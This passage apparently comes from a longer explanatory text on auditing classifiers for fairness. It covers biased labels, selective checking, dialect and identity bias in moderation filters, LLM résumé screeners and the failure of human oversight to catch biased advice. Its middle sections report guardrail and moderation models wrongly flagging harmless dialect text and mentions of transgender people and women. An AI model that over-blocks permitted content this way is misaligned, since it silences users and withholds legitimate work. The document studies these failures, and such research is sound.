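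Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and which proxies stand in for the real goal. Such a record would have made someone defend the use of cost in the health algorithm, though it would not have revealed the size of the bias. The next step is to compare the scores with another outcome that is closer to the purpose. Suppose the benefits office, which predicts whether a claim contains an error, mainly wants to recover money. Claims that score 0.6 might be wrong equally often in both groups, while the typical error is £30 in group A and £300 in group B. The score would be calibrated for errors, but an office that relied on it would still send too many inspectors to group A.

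### Dialect and identity in text filters

Labels for text often record an annotator's opinion. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American Vernacular English were labeled toxic more often than other tweets in several widely used datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets learned the same pattern. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. A classifier that reproduces the original annotators' judgments will look accurate when tested against their labels, and flagging a harmless tweet that they labeled toxic will count as correct.

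One way around this is to take the label from a different version of the same text. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 requests in five English dialects, and each rewritten request kept the label of the original, so nobody had to judge whether a sentence in dialect was offensive.

One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was almost the same as for Standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful requests in Standard American English, but 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American Vernacular English and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English. A third filter,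 LatentGuard, caught more harmful requests in African American Vernacular English (52.4%) than in Standard American English (37.3%). These extra flags were correct because the requests were harmful, although Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging.

Random typing errors that altered the requests by a similar amount did not reproduce the pattern, which suggests that the filters react to dialect rather than to any unusual spelling. Retraining a model of the same type as NSFW-T on equal amounts of each variety removed the disparity, so a shortage of dialect in the training data can cause this bias even if no annotator is prejudiced. The main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect. The published examples rely heavily on spellings such as "sittin'" and "da". Using a second model to translate them back into standard English can confirm their meaning, but not that anyone writes this way.

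Mentioning a group can also trigger a filter. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied four filters that remove text before a language model trains on it, and three "guardrail" models that screen what users and language models write. Among web sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Another guardrail, Llama-Guard, flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men. However, one list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

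These are selection rates, so part of the difference could come from what the sentences say. For example, sentences about women might more often advertise pornography. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences to check whether the flags were justified. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by the guardrails. That is strong evidence that the systems remove a lot of acceptable text, but the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages don't describe flagged text in general. Showing that the systems make more mistakes about one group would require comparing the students' verdicts across groups.

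Overzealous filters can still miss most abuse. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested automatic moderation on the live-streaming site Twitch and found that it flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, checks for both kinds of mistake, because missing hate speech leaves people exposed to it and removing acceptable posts keeps people out of public discussion.

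*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found problems with the fairness and robustness of four moderation classifiers, including Google's Perspective and one from OpenAI. One of its robustness tests used a language model to reword comments, and the researchers acknowledge that this may sometimes have changed how harmful a comment was. A reworded comment needs a new label whenever its meaning may have changed, because otherwise the test can count a correct response as a failure.

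### The cases nobody checks

The benefits office checked all 2,000 claims to evaluate its classifier. Most organizations check only the cases they flag, which is known as the selective labels problem.

If the office had checked only the claims it flagged, it could not calculate the FNR. Suppose that 250 of group B's unflagged claims were wrong instead of 50. The PPV would still be 75%, but the FNR would be 62.5% instead of 25%, and the office could not tell the difference from its records.

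Some databases make this worse by recording every unchecked claim as correct. The office would then calculate an FNR of zero for both groups, and an FPR for group A of 14.3% instead of 16.7%. A new model trained on these records would learn that the kinds of claims the old model missed are safe. Leaving out the unchecked claims is better, but the new model would then learn only from claims that the old one flagged, and might score ordinary claims too high, as Amsterdam's Smart Check probably did.

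The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, as the Department for Work and Pensions does. Suppose the benefits office checks 100 of group A's 600 unflagged claims and finds 17 wrong. Each sampled claim stands for six, so the office estimates that it missed 102 wrong claims. Its estimated FNR is 102/(300 + 102), or about 25%. However, the sample's margin of error is about 7 points, so the true FNR could be between about 16% and 33%. Group B's estimate would be even less certain because the group has fewer wrong claims to find.

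A hundred checks per group would therefore reveal a very large gap but not a moderate one. The office could improve the estimate by sampling more heavily among claims just below the threshold, where more of the missed errors are likely to be. It would then have to weight each claim by the number of claims it represents, and it would still need some low-scoring claims to test the model where it rates errors least likely. Most people in a random sample will have done nothing wrong, so the office should use documents it already holds wherever it can, instead of demanding bank statements from everyone.

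### A hiring model that only looked fair

Narla's warning about resampled hiring data is based on an experiment that shows what biased test labels can hide. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier field experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones, so the labels are known to favor younger applicants.

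The researchers trained classifiers to imitate the employers. Before training, they applied a common fairness fix, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then let each classifier select the top 16% of applicants and compared the false positive rates. A false positive here is a selected applicant who was labeled as someone who should not get a callback.

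When measured against the employers' original decisions, a random forest classifier had an FPR 3.1 points lower for younger applicants than for older ones, so it seemed to favor older people slightly. The researchers then corrected the test labels. To decide which labels to change, they estimated how much being younger would have raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They turned some younger applicants' callbacks into rejections and some older applicants' rejections into callbacks until the rates were equal. Against the corrected labels, the same classifier's FPR was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points.

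Equalizing the callback rates had not removed the employers' preference from individual decisions. Young applicants whom employers had called back because of their age were still labeled as good candidates, so a classifier that chose them was scored as correct. When the random forest was also trained on corrected labels, its gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, but it became slightly worse at predicting callbacks.

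The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Changing young people's callbacks to rejections and old people's rejections to callbacks will tend to push the measured gap toward favoring the young. The procedure as printed also changes the older applicants' rejections in which age seems to have mattered least, although its stated aim implies changing those in which age mattered most. Nobody knows which of the invented applicants would have done the job well, but equal callback rates are a reasonable standard here because the economists designed the two groups to be equally qualified. An employer with ordinary applicants can't assume that and would have to examine the decisions.

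### How to recheck labels

A recheck should cover labels of every kind. If the benefits office rechecked only confirmed flags, its PPV could not rise. Suppose the inspectors also rechecked the 100 flags in group A that their colleagues had dismissed, and found that 20 of those claims were wrong. The PPV would then be 65% instead of 60%. The office should therefore recheck random samples from all four cells of the two-by-two table, separately for each group, and use the results to correct the cell counts.

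Rechecking only a sample of labels adds uncertainty. If inspectors rechecked 100 of group A's 300 confirmed flags and overturned 20, the best estimate would again be 60 mistaken labels among the 300. But the true number could be from about 37 to 83, which puts the PPV between roughly 54% and 66% if the dismissed flags were correctly dismissed.

The inspectors should not see the score, the flag or the earlier label, and the office should shuffle the sampled claims so that their order doesn't reveal any of these. Otherwise an inspector may look harder for errors in a flagged claim, or defer to a colleague's label. Hiding the claimant's group is harder, because a name, an address or a way of writing can reveal it. Removing names and photographs is usually worthwhile in a benefits claim, where they are irrelevant to whether the rent is right. The case for hiding the group is weaker for text,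 because Sap's experiment suggests that annotators make fewer mistakes about a dialect when they know what it is. Recruiting people who know the dialect is therefore better than hiding it.

The new labels also have to come from a source independent of the classifier. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, tested a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored its predictions for 76 patients twice, first against expert-approved outlines, then against outlines from another model trained on some of the same expert examples. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.897 to 0.973 because the two models made similar mistakes.

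The fairness results also changed. None of 63 tests for group differences was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine-made labels, all for age. The measured age gap shrank from 2.7 points on a 100-point scale with the expert labels to 0.6 with the machine-made ones. It became significant only because the scores varied much less from patient to patient.

Machine-made labels can also exaggerate a gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, found that a model outlined breast tumors less accurately in younger women. The age gap looked 40% larger when measured against machine-made labels than against experts' labels. A model trained on the machine-made labels had a 66% larger gap even when scored against the experts' labels. Neither study involved a classifier that flags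 people, but an office that used a second fraud model to confirm the first one's flags would run the same risks.

A model can still help to find suspect labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and look for places where its confident predictions differ from the recorded labels. They then compare the frequency and direction of these differences across groups. The method does not require correct labels, but a difference may be the model's mistake instead of the annotator's. It is a good way to choose what inspectors should check first. But correcting only the labels that differ from the model's predictions would bring the labels closer to those predictions and make the model look more accurate than it is. The estimate of how many labels are wrong should therefore come from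 the random sample.

### When labelers disagree

If two inspectors disagree about how much rent a claimant pays, at least one is wrong, and a bank statement can settle it. Other disagreements persist after both people see the same evidence. In a study by Stranisci and colleagues, students who judged whether sentences of web text should be filtered out agreed on 85% of them, and their written reasons help explain the rest. They chose to remove 41 sentences because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for escorts, because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Averaging such judgments into one "correct" label would hide a choice about what the filter is for.

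A difference in style can also look like an error. In one set of skin images that Parikh, Frank and colleagues used, some annotators drew tight outlines around a lesion and others drew loose ones. Either style can be acceptable, but if the annotators who draw loose outlines label most images of darker skin, the difference in style becomes a difference between groups. An organization can prevent this by assigning cases to annotators at random and recording who labeled what.

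To separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, a reviewer can show both labelers the full evidence and the written rule and ask them to explain their decisions. If one of them changes their mind, that person's original label was probably a mistake. If both understand the rule and still disagree, the organization should keep both labels and calculate the metrics under each. A gap that appears under both sets of labels does not depend on whose opinion counts, but if it appears under only one, the organization has to decide what the rule should mean before it adjusts the classifier.

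The 60 disputed claims in group A could be an example of this. Suppose they all involve money from relatives, which the first inspectors counted as income and the second inspectors counted as gifts. Group A's PPV is 75% under one reading of the rule and 60% under the other, and more inspections won't show which reading is right. The office has to clarify the rule, tell claimants what it means, and apply it to both groups' labels before it compares them again.

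## What people reading cases can find that metrics miss

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office has settled its rule about money from relatives and corrected its labels, so its eight counts are now right. The case for having people read claims anyway starts from a short argument:

1. A group metric uses only each case's prediction or score, its label and the person's group.
2. Two systems that produce the same counts therefore get the same result on every group metric.
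3. Two such systems can still differ in ways that affect whether they are fair.
4. So no collection of group metrics, however large, can settle whether a system is fair.

The argument shows that an auditor needs information from outside the table, but that information might come from better records or a causal model instead of from people reading cases.

### Two banks with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues proved that such pairs of systems exist by constructing one. Their pair can be described as two banks, each with two equally large groups of applicants. A is 1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other, and Y is 1 for people who would repay a loan and −1 for people who would not.

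The first bank knows which language each applicant speaks at home, which matches their group exactly and so has the value A. It also has a measure of their financial activity, X, which equals Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The groups repay at very different rates:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a)),

or 88% in one group and 12% in the other. The score that best predicts repayment is A + X, so an applicant gets two more points for speaking one language than for speaking the other.

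The second bank knows only each applicant's wealth, W, and uses it as the score. Repayment depends on wealth alone:

P(Y = 1 | W = w) = 1/(1 + e^(−2w)).

One group is wealthier. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that, in each group, W varies exactly as A + X does at the first bank. The odds of repayment are e^(2(A + X)) at the first bank and e^(2W) at the second, so a given score also means the same chance of repayment at both. If each bank approves everyone with a score above zero, both get these results:

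| | Group with A = 1 | Group with A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 88% | 12% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 97.7% | 50% |
| Approved, among those who would not | 50% | 2.3% |

Most people would judge the banks differently. At the first bank, two applicants with identical finances get different scores because of the language they speak at home, which Hardt and colleagues liken to profiling. At the second, equally wealthy applicants always get the same score, and the inequality comes from outside the bank.

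The two banks also need different remedies to satisfy equalized odds. The first only has to stop using language, while the second has to take a point from everyone in the wealthier group and give one to everyone in the other, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". An auditor who has only the table can't tell which remedy applies.

Even when reviewers can see the inputs, the data may not show what causes repayment. A single dataset could contain language, financial activity and wealth, with wealth always equal to the sum of the other two, and fit both causal accounts. To choose between them, someone has to know what the columns mean and how their values arise. This example uses carefully chosen distributions, so it proves that the ambiguity can occur but not that it is common.

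### What the eight counts leave out

A false positive rate counts every wrong flag equally, however much harm it causes. Suppose each of group A's 100 wrong flags delays a payment by one day, but each of group B's 50 delays it by 30 days because those claimants have to wait for an interpreter. Group A's false positive rate is still 2.7 times group B's, but the average delay per honest claimant is 0.17 days in group A and 1.9 days in group B, about 11 times as long.

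Favorable decisions can also differ in value. *Classification* describes the "glass cliff," in which struggling companies are more likely to appoint women and people of color as chief executives, and then tend to replace them with white men if the company performs badly. A check for equal appointment rates would not detect this pattern.

Metrics also don't show why a classifier made a mistake. Suppose the office's software cuts off surnames after 12 letters, so some claimants' names don't match their bank records and the classifier flags them. The false positive rate would rise for groups with long surnames, but many other faults could have the same effect. Someone who read 20 of the wrongly flagged cases would probably notice the cut-off names, and would know to repair the software instead of changing the threshold.

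Automated checks of a system's internals can also miss bias. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) measures bias in programs written by language models by scanning them for rules that explicitly treat groups differently. The researchers acknowledge that the scan may miss bias that works through proxies, because recognizing a proxy requires assumptions specific to the field. For example, a hiring program might deduct points for employment gaps without mentioning sex, but a reader who knows that women usually take more parental leave than men would question that rule.

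A metric cannot compare groups that nobody recorded. A caseworker might notice that many wrongly flagged claimants are foster carers, whose allowances arrive irregularly, although the form has no box for fostering. *Classification* warns that recorded categories can also be misleading or too coarse. Fairness research has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found that common ways of handling datasets limit the reach and reliability of the field's findings.

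Metrics computed from a table of predictions also can't show whether anyone should be making those predictions. *Classification* describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts people's income from their DNA. Its model would probably rely on ancestry, and people could reasonably object to being judged by their genes even if the company equalized every error rate. The textbook suggests that when people can't agree on an adequate target, the right response may be to stop using machine learning for the decision.

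Finally, a system can be insulting or useless even when the metrics show no gap between groups. If the office uses a language model to write to flagged claimants, the letters might tell people with foreign names to find a relative who speaks English. The flags, and therefore all eight counts, would be the same if the letters were polite. Uselessness is harder to spot because a system that is equally useless for every group can look fair.

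### A résumé screener that could not tell applicants apart

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight free AI chat services as résumé screeners. Some companies offered "fast" and "slow" versions, which brought the total to 13 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

Webster wrote three fictitious résumés, each for a particular job. A senior finance manager applied to be a finance director at PepsiCo, and a store's human resources (HR) manager applied for an HR job at a large company. A bank team manager with a degree in graphic design applied to be a senior vice president in American Express's fraud division. Three recruiters with an average of 18 years' experience all ranked the applicants in that order, with mean scores of 76, 55 and 33 out of 100.

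The bias test varied only the name and email address. The names suggested Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The paper reports 18 names per résumé, although its appendix lists 24 first names. Each model rated every version from 1 to 100 three times, in a new chat each time. Webster compared each group's ratings with those of the same résumé without a name.

The results had no consistent direction. The fast version of Gemini marked the weakest résumé down by 8 to 24 points when it had a name, whichever group the name suggested. The fast version of LeChat, from the French company Mistral, marked white men's HR résumés down by 6.3 points. Grok 3 seemed almost neutral. It gave every finance and HR résumé a 92 whatever the name, and none of its score differences on the weakest résumé was significant after correction for multiple tests.

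Webster then tested whether the models could assess résumés at all. In one test, Webster submitted each nameless résumé for its own job and the other two. In another, Webster submitted two résumés from a restaurant worker for the finance director job. One was ordinary, and the other was full of irrelevant financial terms, such as in a claim to have overheard discussions of working capital.

| Model | Weakest résumé, no name | Largest average effect of one group's names | Variation in ratings explained by job match | Restaurant worker, ordinary résumé | Restaurant worker, with financial terms |
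|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast | 65.8 | −5.3 | 79% | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini, fast | 62.5 | −23.8 | 52% | 10 | 10 |
| LeChat, slow | 88.8 | −6.3 | 7% | 10 | 89.5 |
| Grok, fast | 92 | −4.8 | 0% | 15 | 92 |

For the HR job, ChatGPT gave the HR manager 83, the fraud applicant 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality", in which a model treats groups alike because it barely distinguishes between applicants. If a screener gave everyone 92 and an employer interviewed everyone above 80, the impact ratio would be 1, and the groups would have equal false positive and false negative rates. The employer could detect the problem from overall accuracy, but only if it had labels.

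The paper's abstract describes several models that looked relatively unbiased but lacked competence, yet its tables clearly show only one. LeChat's slow version was also misled by the financial terms, but it rated matching résumés 36.6 points higher on average than mismatched ones. It also gave the weakest résumé lower scores with names from five of the six groups, but the differences did not remain significant after correction. The study shows that this failure can happen, but it used only three résumés, one prompt and free models from mid-2025 that have since been replaced, so it doesn't show how common the failure is today.

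Webster found the failure with more automated tests, which an employer could repeat every month. Reading Grok's answers would also have revealed it. Grok's explanation for one rating of 92 listed mentorship from a former PepsiCo finance director as a significant strength. According to the résumé, the director had once drawn an accounting diagram on a napkin.

In another example, an appendix to the study reports a highly statistically significant effect of gender on Grok's finance ratings, although every rating was 92. The likely cause is a rounding error in the software, and anyone who looked at the ratings would have dismissed the result.

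*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), which examines "vacuous neutrality" in small language models, also measures bias and usefulness together. Not every test allows this. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular collections of test sentences, label which sentence is stereotyped but have no correct answers, so a model that chose at random would seem unbiased on both.

### Faults in the test questions

People can also read the tests themselves. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and one contradicting it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a language model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. StereoSet adds an unrelated sentence to each of its pairs to check whether the model assigns sensible text a higher probability.

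In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues read the items in four such benchmarks closely and found many of them unsound. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a version of StereoSet in Bangla, lists five of the faults they described and the number of its own sentences that each one affected:

| Fault | Sentences affected |
|---|---|
| The item compares unrelated groups or attributes | 58 |
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | 47 |
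| The wording is unnatural | 35 |
| The options do not properly express a stereotype and its opposite | 15 |
| The item applies a stereotype about a broad group to a narrower one | 9 |

Such faults make a score hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's pairs are unsound, and a model chooses at random between the sentences in those pairs. If it prefers the stereotype in 70% of the sound pairs, it will score 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. Now suppose the stereotyped sentences in the unsound pairs read more naturally, so a model prefers them 80% of the time. A model with no preference in the sound pairs would then score 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80%, which is also 62%. Reading the pairs would help to distinguish these two cases, whereas a confidence interval would not.

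Later work has fixed only some of these problems. *BanStereoSet* corrected the affected sentences by hand and kept only those on which at least three annotators agreed. Other researchers revised some of the English pairs in CrowS-Pairs in 2022, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the revised set. However, that study also uses StereoSet, which *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes as "uniquely suited" to its purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) includes CrowS-Pairs in its software library but acknowledges that some pairs are low-quality or invalid, so it lets users supply their own.

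Benchmarks in general have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, on bias and many other subjects. Almost all had a weakness in how they defined, tested or scored what they were meant to measure, or in their conclusions. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the review can't show whether newer benchmarks are better. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

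Some newer benchmarks include human review from the start. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its benchmark by first having a language model label every candidate item with a type of bias and discard those it classifies as neutral. Experts then screen the rest, and an item stays in only if most of the researchers confirm the model's label. This should remove many bad items, but nobody sees the items that the model wrongly classified as neutral. The procedure also drops items on which people and the model disagree, some of which may contain bias that the model missed.

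Even when test items are well written, a model's apparent bias can change with their wording, formatting and answer design. *BiAxisBias* (2026) therefore keeps each stereotype the same and varies how the test presents it.

### People and metrics on the same system

In Amsterdam, the city's metrics showed that the rate of wrong flags differed by nationality, which members of the Participation Council could not have calculated from their own experience. But the council objected to the model's inputs and its use of personal data, which error rates do not measure.

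Similarly, in the study of text filters by Stranisci and colleagues, the flag rates showed which groups' mentions the filters flagged most often, and the students who read flagged texts found that many of the flags were unjustified.

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* compared human and software judgments of the same outputs. A language model labeled bias in the reasoning that other models produced before writing a program. The researchers then checked 216 examples by hand and agreed with 82% of the labels, leaving about 39 disagreements. That level of agreement is reasonably good for comparing averages, but too low for judging whether a particular program is biased. The researchers also checked only for the kind of bias they had already defined, so the check could not show what else a reader might have found.

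None of this work compared human review and metrics on the same cases with equal time and resources. It shows that each method can find faults the other misses, but not which finds more.

### What better data and metrics can do

The office can collect data on much of what the eight counts omit. If it records how long each check delays a payment, it can compare the groups' average delays as easily as their FPRs. It can add a box for fostering to the form and test the software with long surnames. It can also submit deliberately unsuitable cases to the classifier, as Webster did with résumés. A causal model that sets out whether language or wealth influences repayment could distinguish Hardt and colleagues' two banks and predict what would happen if a bank stopped using one of its inputs.

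Statistics also reveal patterns that nobody could see in individual cases, such as the unequal risk of a needless check in the benefits office. *Classification* mentions that a model can predict a patient's gender very accurately from a photograph of the retina. A person looking through such photographs would have little reason to suspect this, but a simple statistical test could reveal it.

A recent example is BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and a model that relies on a stereotype will choose a person instead. Someone who read these questions would probably consider them a sensible test of bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. BBQ's accuracy rankings resembled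 those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests.

A likely explanation is that a model that reasons well detects when the text doesn't answer the question, even if it might apply stereotypes elsewhere. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. But Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. BBQ's weak match with other bias tests could therefore be partly because the tests define "bias" differently, and not only because of a fault in BBQ.

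Reading cases is also a poor way to find rare faults or estimate how common they are. If a fault affects one wrong flag in 100, someone who reads 50 wrong flags chosen at random has about a 60% chance of missing it. Someone who does find it may overestimate how often it happens.

So the argument supports a narrower claim, that reading cases can help people find new things to measure. The office will add a box for fostering only after somebody notices that foster carers have a problem, and reading claims or listening to claimants is a good way to notice. The argument does not show that reading can replace measurement, or that it is the only way to learn what a table omits. A language model could do some of that reading, but people would still have to decide whether what it found was unfair.

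More data of the same kind would not show which account of the two banks is true, so someone has to defend the assumptions in a causal model. Even with complete records of delays, the office would still have to decide how many days of delay for honest claimants it should accept to catch one more wrong claim, and whether it should score claimants at all.

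## How human checks fail

Organizations more often ask people to approve or override a model's recommendations than to read sampled cases. This case-by-case oversight corrects a biased model only if people reject its biased recommendations more often than its sound ones and don't introduce biases of their own.

Researchers have described several ways human review can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard the advice even when it is good. Reviewers can also rely on advice selectively, following it only when it fits what they already believe.

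### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to imitate work. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay, to imitate borrowing.

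The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30% on each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the models' accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

In one study, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair model's grades and a third saw a generic model's. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair model's users that it would not.

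Despite the warning, the professionals followed both kinds of model equally often, but neither very often. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

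Even this weak influence changed the pattern of discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favored women and Germans, while those who used a generic model favored men and Germans. With a fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. The fair models ignored both characteristics, so it isn't clear why they affected only one bias. One possible reason is that the professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender, and German and Italian participants each tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

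The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues shows people adding their own bias to a model's, but it does not show that they relied on the model's advice selectively. The researchers conclude that people overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences, and followed discriminatory advice more often when it matched those preferences. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with a fair model, a generic model or no model. A recruiter who prefers men will agree more often with a model that prefers men, even if she gives its advice the same weight every time.

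Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than a model could, but they wanted more guidance on when to override one. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers fit the incentives in the experiment, which paid people for picking good performers and not for being fair.

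*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's account for general readers of the Commission's work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this for the generic models, because professionals who used them discriminated against women, while those who decided alone did not.

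### Five résumés in four minutes

People followed advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and pick three for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected him had to pick either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

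Every participant first chose candidates without advice, then with simulated recommendations whose bias the researchers controlled. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each of the two groups. Moderately biased advice favored either white candidates or the other group, as often as three real language models favored white candidates when ranking résumés. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

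| Advice | Advice favoring white candidates (high-status / low-status jobs) | Choices favoring white candidates, high-status jobs | Choices favoring white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% / 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% / 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% / 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% / 100% | 90% | 85% |
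| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% / 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, people chose the two groups about equally often; the 41% for low-status jobs did not differ significantly from the result with neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the advice almost exactly. They resisted severely biased advice slightly but still favored the recommended group in 85% to 91% of rounds.

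A low opinion of the advice did little to protect people from its bias. Among those who called the advice poor, severe bias against white candidates still made them 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor those candidates for high-status jobs. Among those who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias that followed racial stereotypes moved choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes moved them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one, but this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

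The participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links ideas, in this case race and social status. Employers often use such tests in bias training. People who took the test before screening résumés chose against stereotypes about 13 points more often than people who took it afterwards. Severely biased advice changed choices much more than this. The test's effect is also uncertain, because task order had a significant effect overall but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from thinking about stereotypes rather than from learning one's own score.

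The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse one. A person with no reason to prefer one résumé may sensibly follow a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can decide close calls, which are common when there are many applications. It did not test whether people would choose a clearly worse candidate because a model recommended him, since the simulated advice never recommended the unqualified one.

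This may explain much of the difference from the European experiment. The applicants there differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons for choosing. The professionals also had money at stake, and the researchers had told them whether the model might discriminate. Wilson's participants came from an online panel and believed the study was about whether AI advice resembled human judgment and saved time.

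### How following the advice passes on its bias

Suppose caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office see the classifier's flag on every claim and then decide whether to check it. If they simply follow the classifier on a share w of claims, whatever the group, and use their own judgment on the rest, then

final gap = w × classifier's gap + (1 − w) × caseworkers' own gap.

The classifier's gap in false positive rates between the two groups is 10.4 percentage points. Even if the caseworkers' own judgments had no gap, following the classifier on 60% of claims would leave a gap of about 6 points, twice the office's limit of three. To get below the limit, they would have to follow it on fewer than 29% of claims, which would leave the office little reason to use a classifier. The caseworkers are also unlikely to override it that often, since three in four of its flags are correct in both groups.

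Selective reliance can make the final decisions less equal than the model's. If caseworkers accepted 90% of the wrong flags in group A but only 50% of those in group B, the FPRs would be 15.0% and 3.1%, and the gap would grow to 11.9 points. With the same acceptance rates, even a classifier with an FPR of 10% in both groups would lead to unequal results, with 9% of honest claimants checked in group A and 5% in group B. An audit of the classifier alone would not show this gap, so the office also needs to measure it in the final decisions.

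A heavy workload makes people more likely to accept advice they would question if they had time. The office's classifier flags 600 claims. Reading each file for half an hour would take 300 hours, and a team with 50 hours could spend only five minutes on each. Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to imitate the time pressure on real recruiters, because such pressure may lead people to use mental shortcuts. But everyone in the experiment had the same limit, so the results can't show how much of the bias would disappear with more time.

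### Showing people the model's bias

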